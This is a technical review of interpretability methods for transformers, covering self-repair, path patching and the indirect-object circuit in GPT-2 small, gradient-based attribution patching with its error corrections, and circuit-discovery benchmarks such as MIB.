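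Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the normalisation scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which change the model's confidence in this way but have little direct effect on the logits. They are easy to miss with direct logit attribution.

### Later layers read the sum nonlinearly

John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects to treating the residual stream's additive updates as a form of linearity. If we add a vector v to the stream at one layer, the output of every nonlinear layer after it can change too, so the stream several layers later is not the old stream plus v, or even the old stream plus some simple function of v.

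Hewitt adds that any network can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs. Without residual connections, the latest layer has a weight of 1 and all the others 0, so the existence of such a sum does not make the effect of an intervention predictable. Hewitt accepts that predictions are log-linear in the last layer. Hewitt also accepts that, in experiments, additive changes often carry through a network surprisingly well, perhaps because residual connections make suitable functions easier to learn, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

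The objection has little force against a component's direct contribution, which no later layer processes. Apart from the final scale, direct contributions add exactly. A patch, however, measures the component's whole effect on the output, which Rushing and Nanda split up as follows:

change in logit = change in the component's own contribution + changes in the contributions of later heads and MLPs + effect of the new scale

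Only the first term follows from the argument for logits. The second term passes through softmaxes and activation functions and can be large. In one of their illustrations, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, but patching it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. They call this self-repair and found it on ordinary text in models of several sizes and families. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so patching out a helpful head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the normalisation.

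*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla, DeepMind's large language model, on multiple-choice questions. Among the 45 components with the largest direct effects, the total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat", and for the top two it was much lower than the direct effect.

Effects can add even when direct and total effects differ. If a later MLP always cancelled 70% of what an earlier head wrote, the head's total effect would be 30% of its direct effect, but the effects of several such heads would still sum. Additivity fails when the cancelled share depends on what else is in the residual stream, and the variation between tokens suggests that it often does.

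Researchers therefore have to measure case by case whether total effects add in logits. For one connection in the IOI circuit, Kadu and colleagues found that a head's separately measured effect was off by a median of only 2.62% after an earlier head changed. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a head in the same circuit whose interaction of −2.281 nearly cancels its pure indirect effect of 2.575.

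## Patching single paths: the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2

Ordinary patching of an attention head combines the head's direct effect on the logits with its effects through all later heads and MLPs. The resulting number doesn't show which route the effect took.

Suppose that noising head A lowers the logit difference by 3. A might write nothing useful to the output itself and instead supply head B with information that B turns into 3 points. Or A might add 5 points directly, while B reads A's output and takes 2 points off again. An ordinary patch gives the same result in both cases. Path patching separates them by letting the changed activation reach only one receiver. The numbers below are falls in the logit difference:

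| Patch | A acts through B | A acts directly and B adjusts the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch of A | 3 | 3 |
| Only the path from A to the output | 0 | 5 |
| Only the path from A through B | 3 | −2 |

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) introduced path patching in a study of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths through any network.

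### The four runs

The researcher chooses a sender, which is the head to patch, and a receiver. The receiver can be the residual stream after the last layer or one of the three inputs of a later head. A head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the value is what the head copies. Wang and colleagues then run the model four times:

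1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output, but freeze all other heads at their clean outputs. Let the model recompute the MLPs and layer normalisations. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the clean prompt with the sender left alone and the saved input inserted at the receiver. Let the model recompute everything after the receiver, and compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run.

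Freezing the other heads stops the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. The MLPs stay unfrozen, so a "direct" path in this study includes routes through MLPs. This makes the direct effect broader than the one direct logit attribution computes. The method is a form of noising and measures the total indirect effect restricted to one path.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the general method with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. If we write out the whole computation and number each occurrence of the input x, the output is

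x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Each numbered copy is the start of one path. An ordinary patch of f₀ uses the corrupted input at both x₁ and x₃. Changing only x₁ patches the direct path from f₀ to the output, while changing only x₃ patches the path from f₀ through f₁. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, because a path can go through the layer or skip it. The 24 attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small give about 17 million paths, without counting separate heads and token positions, so researchers must choose which to test.

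### A variable with two values at once

Path patching measures what causal inference calls a path-specific effect. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate it with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Patients with pneumonia take antibiotics, and in the paper's model AZT, pneumonia and antibiotics each affect survival directly. One could ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Fixing antibiotics this way blocks the path from pneumonia through antibiotics to survival but keeps pneumonia's direct effect on survival.

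No set of experiments on patients can determine this effect in general, because pneumonia would need its value with AZT on one path and its value without AZT on the other. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a "recanting witness", after a witness who changes their story. Experiments can determine the corresponding effect for painkillers, since headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

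Path patching deliberately makes the sender a recanting witness by passing its corrupted activation to the receiver and its clean activation everywhere else. The researcher can do this because they have both values for the same model and pair of prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the patched output is exactly the outcome that Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect requires.

Avin and colleagues note that the problem also does not arise in linear models. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of its coefficients, whatever the values on other paths. In a nonlinear model, the effect may depend on those values.

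### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" the subject. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

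For the corrupted prompts, which they call pABC, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store. Charlie gave a bottle of milk to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so nothing marks one of the first two names as the answer. They also used pABC for knockouts, a form of mean ablation that replaces a component's activation with its average over pABC prompts from the same template. Averages over the original prompts would have kept the information that some name occurs twice.

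The researchers worked backwards from the logits, first patching the direct path from each head at the last token to the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero). On average, these Name Mover heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors of name tokens through each head's value and output matrices and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These Negative Name Mover heads also attend to names but lower the names' logits, which may keep the model from being overconfident.

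Next came the question of why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into their queries picked out four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition heads. These attend from the last token to the second "John", and patching them made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John". Their output contains two signals, one for the subject's name and one for the position where it first occurred. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition heads with activations from prompts that kept, randomised or reversed each one. The resulting logit differences were:

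| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 or 4.93, depending on the name signal. The effects of the two signals are therefore nearly additive, and position matters more. A weighted sum of the two signals fits the six values with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference.

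The S-Inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching into the S-Inhibition heads' values and keys at the second "John" identified the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, and patching into the Induction heads' keys identified the Previous Token heads. To check the position signal, the researchers patched the Duplicate Token and Induction heads together, using activations from sentences with altered positions. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its positions had less than 8% of that effect.

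Wang and colleagues found the last group, the Backup Name Movers, which did not show up in path patching of the intact model. When they knocked out all three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the first experiment in the damaged model and selected the eight heads that now had a direct effect of more than 2%. Four of these resemble ordinary Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the subject.

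The full circuit has 26 heads:

| Group | Heads | Position where active |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after the first "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token |
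| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token |

### How the model arrives at "Mary"

According to this account, the model completes the sentence as follows:

1. At "and", the Previous Token heads record that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", the Duplicate Token heads attend to the first "John" and write down where it is. The Induction heads attend to "and", where they find the record left in step 1, and add the same kind of pointer.
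3. At the final "to", the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy the pointer, along with some information about the name itself.
4. Also at "to", the Name Movers use this information in their queries. It steers them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The Negative Name Movers lower it somewhat.

Most of the circuit deals with "John", and it copies "Mary" only in the last step. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated pattern, but here they mainly supply a position.

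If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model ranked the subject above the indirect object 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentences were about the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

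### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test faithfulness, the researchers kept the 26 heads at their positions, knocked out all other heads, and left the MLPs in place. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. If the model has two copies of a circuit and needs only one, either copy is faithful by itself. The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still perform about equally well, whichever heads are removed. There are too many combinations to test them all. For random sets and for whole groups of heads, the performance gap was small. But when the researchers built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original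 logit difference. One of these sets contained two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head. So the circuit fails the hardest version of the test, and the researchers couldn't say what was missing.

The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. A head may matter only once others are removed, so for each head the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first. For example, with the other three S-Inhibition heads removed, removing 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but some only narrowly. Removing 9.0 lowered the difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the original 3.56.

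A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Wang and colleagues left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and three heads with less clear attention patterns. The remaining 13 heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit. But knocking out heads at random, or whole groups of them, easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

### From single paths to a diagram

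Each path effect is exact for the prompts the researchers used to measure it. Combining the effects into a diagram requires assuming that a path's effect with everything else clean indicates how much the path matters when other parts change. It also requires assuming that paths with small effects are dispensable together as well as one at a time.

Nonlinear steps can break both assumptions. Suppose a neuron fires only when it receives both a signal directly from head A and a signal from A through head B. Patching either path alone switches the neuron off, and patching both has the same effect, so the combined effect isn't the sum of the separate ones.

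In the study, the Backup Name Movers looked unimportant until the researchers removed the Name Movers. Similarly, knocking out any one of the MLPs after the first layer left the model able to do the task, but knocking out all of them brought the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The diagram contains only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work.

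Another way to check a diagram is to test all its paths together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for two induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The standard explanation names one source for each of a head's three inputs. The query and the value come directly from token vectors, and the key comes from a previous-token head. They gave every other path into the induction heads text from a random passage and measured how much the model's loss on each token changed. On their scale, 100% means no change, and 0% means as much change as corrupting every path through the two heads:

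| Restricted input | First explanation | With more paths from nearby tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

Even the improved explanation accounts for less than half of what these heads do. The joint test of its parts leaves 71.8% unexplained. The separate tests leave 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% unexplained (first column), which add up to 133.9%. The difference between this sum and the joint result doesn't by itself prove that the paths interact, because the scale uses absolute changes in loss and errors in opposite directions can cancel in the joint test.

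### The circuit as an answer key

Researchers found the IOI circuit by hand, identified the roles and token positions of its heads, and knocked out whole groups as well as single heads. It has become the most common benchmark for automatic circuit-finding methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. They find that the interaction's sign mostly follows the head groups.

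Many of these tests score a method by how well it recovers the manual circuit. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an average ROC AUC of 97% over IOI and two other tasks. ROC AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random member of the manual circuit above a random non-member. *IBCircuit* (2026) also treats the search as sorting components into members and non-members, and *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports the share of the circuit's nodes that each method finds.

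A search algorithm can agree with the manual circuit and still do badly when tested on the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared how many of 15 heads from the manual circuit several algorithms recovered. The best recovered 10, but its circuit scored 0.217 for faithfulness when the researchers set everything outside it to zero. Another algorithm recovered 9 and scored 0.883.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mainly score circuits by how closely they match the full model, rather than against an answer key. Their benchmark has four tasks, including IOI, and tests circuits of ten sizes, with 0 as the best score. Patching each connection separately scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, compared with 0.72 for random circuits. The researchers suggest that they may have used too few examples, but also that the effects of patching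 connections separately may poorly predict the effect of patching them together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition on this benchmark.

The circuit is now so well known that it is hard to use for testing AI systems that do interpretability research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and graded its explanations of the heads against the published ones. When asked about the circuit without any experiments, the model listed heads and their roles from memory. The agent did not rely on memory alone, since its performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise. But because the model can recall published findings,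 a correct answer on this task is weak evidence that an agent can analyse an unfamiliar circuit.

There is also evidence that the manual circuit is incomplete. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied the rare prompts on which GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name. When they replaced the outputs of all heads outside the manual circuit with averages, it gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. They then searched for missing heads and added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit. On new prompts, these additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points.

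The score used to compare circuits can be misleading too. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, swapped connections in the IOI circuit for others to make alternatives of equal size. They ran each circuit on new prompts, replacing activations outside it with those from other prompts, and measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model. The original circuit did so 99% of the time. They then compared it with each alternative by faithfulness, measured as KL divergence from the model's output. The circuit that agreed with the model less often had the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 33.9% when they were averages (mean ablation). The second figure is partly due to a mismatch in method, since the agreement test never used averages. Even so, a search that maximises faithfulness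 under mean ablation could pass over the better circuit.

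## Estimating patches with gradients

Patching every component of a large model separately takes too many forward passes. For one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in *AtP*, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. It explicitly assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation.

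A backward pass computes the gradient of the output, which is how fast the output changes as each activation changes. Training uses the same procedure to adjust a model's weights.

### The first-order estimate

Let h be a component's activation on the clean prompt and h′ its activation on the corrupted one. As before, r and r′ stand for the rest of the residual stream and Φ for the model's output. A Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

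Φ(r, h′) = Φ(r, h) + (h′ − h) · ∇Φ(r, h) + terms in higher powers of h′ − h

where ∇Φ is the gradient with respect to the component's activation. Attribution patching drops the higher terms. Doing the same around the corrupted run gives an estimate for each direction of patching:

noising effect ≈ (h − h′) · ∇Φ(r, h)

denoising effect ≈ (h − h′) · ∇Φ(r′, h′)

Both formulas multiply the same change in activation by a gradient taken from the run that the patch would alter. If a head's output has two entries that change by 2 and −1, with gradients of 0.5 and 0.3, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7.

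Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass. This takes about as much compute as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly as much as two. Patching every head of GPT-2 small at every position of a ten-token prompt takes 1,440 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches, and of patching every neuron, with the same three passes.

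The estimate is exact if the output is an affine function of the activation over the range of the patch. It is useless if the gradient is zero at the starting point. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give the example of KL divergence from the clean output. This divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so its gradient is also zero and every component gets a score of zero. They use measures such as the logit difference instead.

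### A patch across a curve

Suppose the output is a sigmoid of one activation, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and a patch changes x from 6 to −6. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching gives a first-order estimate of −12 × 0.0025 = −0.030, about 3% of the real effect.

Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion helps only a little. The second derivative at 6 is about −0.0025, so the new term, half of that times 12², is −0.177 and brings the estimate to −0.21. The estimate misses most of the fall because both terms describe the curve near 6, and nearly all of the fall happens around 0.

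Averaging the slope along the whole path solves the problem, because the change in a function is the integral of its slope:

σ(−6) − σ(6) = −12 × (average of σ′(x) between 6 and −6)

Five evenly spaced points are enough here:

| x | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0 | −2.4 | −4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.250 | 0.076 | 0.008 |

The average slope is 0.084, and multiplying it by −12 gives −1.00. This method, integrated gradients, needs a separate gradient at every point.

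First-order estimates can also be too large, and they depend on the starting point. The sigmoid rises by 0.498 between inputs of 0 and 6, but the slope at 0 gives an estimate of 1.5 and the slope at 6 gives 0.015. If one input came from the clean prompt and the other from the corrupted prompt, the noising and denoising estimates would differ by a factor of 100, even though there is no second component for the first to interact with. A gap between the two estimates therefore does not measure the interaction.

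### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank components by estimated effect, then patch the highest-ranked ones to measure their real effects. A component whose effect is underestimated may never be patched, whereas an overestimate only leads to one unnecessary patch. They therefore looked for the causes of underestimates and found two.

One cause is the flat part of a curve, as in the sigmoid example. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is exactly a sigmoid of the match between that key and the query. A head that puts nearly all or nearly none of its attention on a token is on a flat part of this curve, and the gradient shows almost no effect even if the patch would redirect the head. The remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and to use the gradient only for what comes after it:

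estimate = Σₖ (new weight on position k − old weight) × (gradient with respect to that weight)

Computing the new weights for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes. For attention components in Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, this fix accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 5 to the output directly and subtracts 4.5 through later layers, for a real effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the real effect.

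To counter this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. They sum the absolute values of the results and divide by the number of layers minus one. If the model in the example has 24 layers and the indirect effect runs through one of them, blocking that layer gives 5, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other 22 passes give 0.05 each. The score is 6.1/23 = 0.27, which is still inaccurate but is about five times the old estimate and may be high enough for the component to be selected for actual patching.

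This second fix helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the effects that cancel vary from prompt to prompt. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the softmax fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. To check for remaining underestimates, they suggest patching random subsets of the low-ranked components. This check also relies on a linear assumption, that the effects within a subset roughly add.

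Kramár and colleagues mainly report how many fewer forward passes their method needs to find the largest effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, reimplemented the two fixes and measured the size of the errors instead. In Pythia-410M, the fixes together lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons.

### Scoring connections

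Syed and colleagues applied the estimate to connections between components. They multiplied the change in the activation that one component passes to another by the gradient with respect to that activation, then kept the connections with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. They compared how well this method, edge attribution patching, and ACDC recovered three circuits that researchers had found by hand. ACDC goes through the connections one by one and removes those that hardly change the output when corrupted. Edge attribution patching did best on two of the circuits, and ACDC did best on the other.

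This is odd, because ACDC uses real patches. Syed and colleagues checked whether very accurate estimates could account for it, using a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as the measured effects. When the researchers moved one badly overestimated activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the output rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the gradient, which captured only the initial slope, overestimated the total change. Running ACDC on the connections that survived the gradient method gave better results than the gradient method alone.

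*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG, which moves the input vectors in steps from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients. It uses five steps, so it takes five times as long as edge attribution patching, although three steps were enough to find faithful circuits on the tasks tested. Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral accurately. According to the paper, EAP-IG's scores do not accurately approximate the effects of patches, even though its circuits are highly faithful.

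More steps would not fix that, because EAP-IG moves the whole input at once, while a patch changes only one activation. Suppose the output is a × b and both activations go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 0. If both move together, the slope with respect to a is b, which averages 0.5 along the path, so a gets a score of 0.5, and so does b. Zhang and Wang point out that such scores mix in the interactions between components. To recover the effect of a single patch, integrated gradients has to move each component separately. They estimate that doing this for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with ten steps per head, would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

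### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang wanted a correction that large models could afford. If δ is the change in an activation, g the gradient and H the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), then

effect of the patch = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching computes only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. The second-order term uses the Hessian, which is far too large to write down, but the Hessian's product with δ takes only one more backward pass. Adding this term leaves an error that shrinks with the cube of the patch's size rather than its square.

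One study found that most of the error in gradient estimates of patches comes from the later layers, not from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network along the patch differed from the curvature of the activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the activation function alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

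The size of the error depends heavily on what the patch replaces. These are median errors for Pythia-410M:

| Component | First-order estimate | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Patching a neuron before or after its activation function is the same intervention, but the gradient estimate is much more accurate after it because there is one less nonlinear step to approximate. The error also depends on the output measure. For neurons in the last layer of the same model, the first-order error was 33.3% for the raw logit and 40.9% for the log-probability, which also passes through a softmax.

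A second-order term can also make an estimate worse. If the patch in the sigmoid example goes from 2 to −6, the true change is −0.88 and the first-order estimate is −0.84. The second-order estimate is −3.40, although a sigmoid can't change by more than 1. To correct this, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several smaller steps and recompute both terms at each one. With five steps, the estimate is −0.91 here and −0.99 for the original patch from 6 to −6.

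Their main comparison looks at the five heads with the largest effects in each task and divides the average error by the range of the true effects:

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients per head, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
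| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too expensive |

With five steps, the correction works very well for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. It helps much less on factual prompts and for IOI in Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubles the error. The poor results are puzzling because integrated gradients for a single head must converge on the effect of the patch with enough steps, yet the last column shows that it is still off by 40% on factual prompts. For Pythia-410M, its error was no lower with 35 steps than with ten. Either these curves bend too sharply for that many steps to approximate accurately, or something other than curvature contributes to the measured error.

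Zhang and Wang also describe a faster method, which computes one Hessian product for all components together and then takes each component's share. But component i's share is ½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes an interaction term for every other component j. The share equals the correction for patching i alone only if those interaction terms sum to zero.

Not every component needs correcting, so they propose a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In the sigmoid example, the score is about 6 for the patch from 6 to −6, high enough to signal a problem, but it is also about 3 for the patch from 2 to −6, where the first-order estimate was fine. On real components in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

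Errors in the first-order estimate can misrank a head. Head 4.11, part of the IOI circuit, has the seventh-largest effect of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, at 0.765. The first-order estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th, and the second-order estimate is 0.404, which ranks it 12th. (Zhang and Wang describe 4.11 as a duplicate token head, but it is listed as a previous token head in the original circuit.) Such errors matter near the cut-off for including a head, but the second-order correction hardly changed the overall ranking, since attribution patching had already found 19 of the top 20 heads.

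### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) instead learn the errors from examples. They noticed that on a given prompt the errors of many components have the same sign, so they patch a small, varied sample of components, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

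For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time on only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, since taking the shift from the largest estimates alone made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next, so a component's errors on past prompts can be used to correct its estimated average effect over many new prompts without more patching. On factual prompts, this removed 75% to 79% of the error in the averages. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, however, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the researchers had measured heads mostly on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large.

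### Results on MIB

On the MIB benchmark, where 0 is the best score, Mueller and colleagues compared real patches of each connection with the gradient methods, which are cheap enough for the larger models:

| Model and task | Real patches | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
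| Gemma-2, IOI | | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1, hard science questions | | 0.18 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG was the best method on average, but plain edge attribution patching beat it in several columns of the benchmark. In Qwen-2.5, both did far better than the real patches they are meant to approximate, perhaps partly because the real patches used fewer examples. No estimate of a single patch can be more accurate than the patch itself, so if the gap is real, the gradient methods must do better for some other reason. For EAP-IG, the reason may be that its gradients come from inputs where many activations have changed together, as they do when a researcher tests a circuit.

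Zhang and Wang tested their correction on six model-task combinations from the same benchmark, scoring each connection in isolation. They report that the five-step version beat both gradient methods in five of the six. On IOI in Gemma-2, plain edge attribution patching had the best score for matching the full model, 0.045 against 0.054. Their scores for the older methods differ from the published ones (0.04 rather than 0.15 for edge attribution patching on IOI in Qwen-2.5), so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

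*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses MIB to test relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with different rules for passing scores backwards through nonlinear steps. It notes that in MIB's code, the one-step version of EAP-IG takes its gradient on the counterfactual prompt, while edge attribution patching takes it on the original, a difference that can by itself change the ranking when the output is nonlinear.

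### Accurate estimates of separate patches

An accurate estimate of a noising effect still contains whatever the real effect contains, including the component's interaction with the rest of the model, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues separate out. Nor does it show what happens when a researcher patches two components together. To second order, the joint change is

g₁ · δ₁ + g₂ · δ₂ + ½ δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + ½ δ₂ᵀH₂₂δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

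Correcting each component separately gives the first four terms. The fifth depends on both components, and Zhang and Wang leave it out because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a circuit may not be faithful when its parts change together, even if the errors in the separate effects are small.

First-order scores always add, because the estimate for a joint patch is by definition the sum of the separate estimates, so their additivity is not evidence about the network. If the output is a × b and both activations start at 0, the first and second derivatives with respect to each activation alone are zero. The first- and second-order estimates for each separate patch are therefore zero, which is correct, but patching both activations to 1 changes the output by 1.

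## How one component's effect depends on the rest of the model

Noising and denoising can give different effects for the same component because the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt in noising and on the corrupted prompt in denoising. Reporting only one of these effects as the component's own contribution means assuming that the interaction between the component and the rest of the model is zero.

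This assumption is weaker than linearity because it requires only that the change in the component and the change in everything else have additive effects on the output. A nonlinear network can satisfy it, but nothing in a transformer guarantees that it holds.

An earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), lists "potential second-order effects" and the hydra effect, another name for self-repair, among the limitations of activation patching. Bereska and Gavves write that such reorganisation undermines methods that assume fixed circuits. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, they link denoising to OR gates and noising to AND gates, although one of their figure captions reverses the pairing.

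*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) criticizes gradient methods such as attribution patching for relying on linear approximation, but does not make this criticism of activation patching itself. For circuit discovery in general, it reports that search algorithms struggle with backup heads and with heads that work against the task, and that a circuit can match the model well on average but poorly on individual prompts. We would expect both problems if a component's effect depends on what the other components are doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured that dependence directly.

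### The route around every component

The residual stream carries information past every component, by a route that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the bypass. A head's bypass consists of the stream entering its layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. An MLP's bypass is the stream after its layer's attention part. In models such as Pythia, which run the attention part and the MLP in parallel on the same input, a head's bypass also includes the output of its layer's MLP.

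A change of prompt nearly always affects the later layers both through the component being studied and around it, and those layers receive the sum of the two effects. Suppose the component is a head that writes a signal changing a later head's keys, while the effect that bypasses it changes the later head's queries. The later head multiplies queries by keys, so the effect of the signal depends on how the queries changed.

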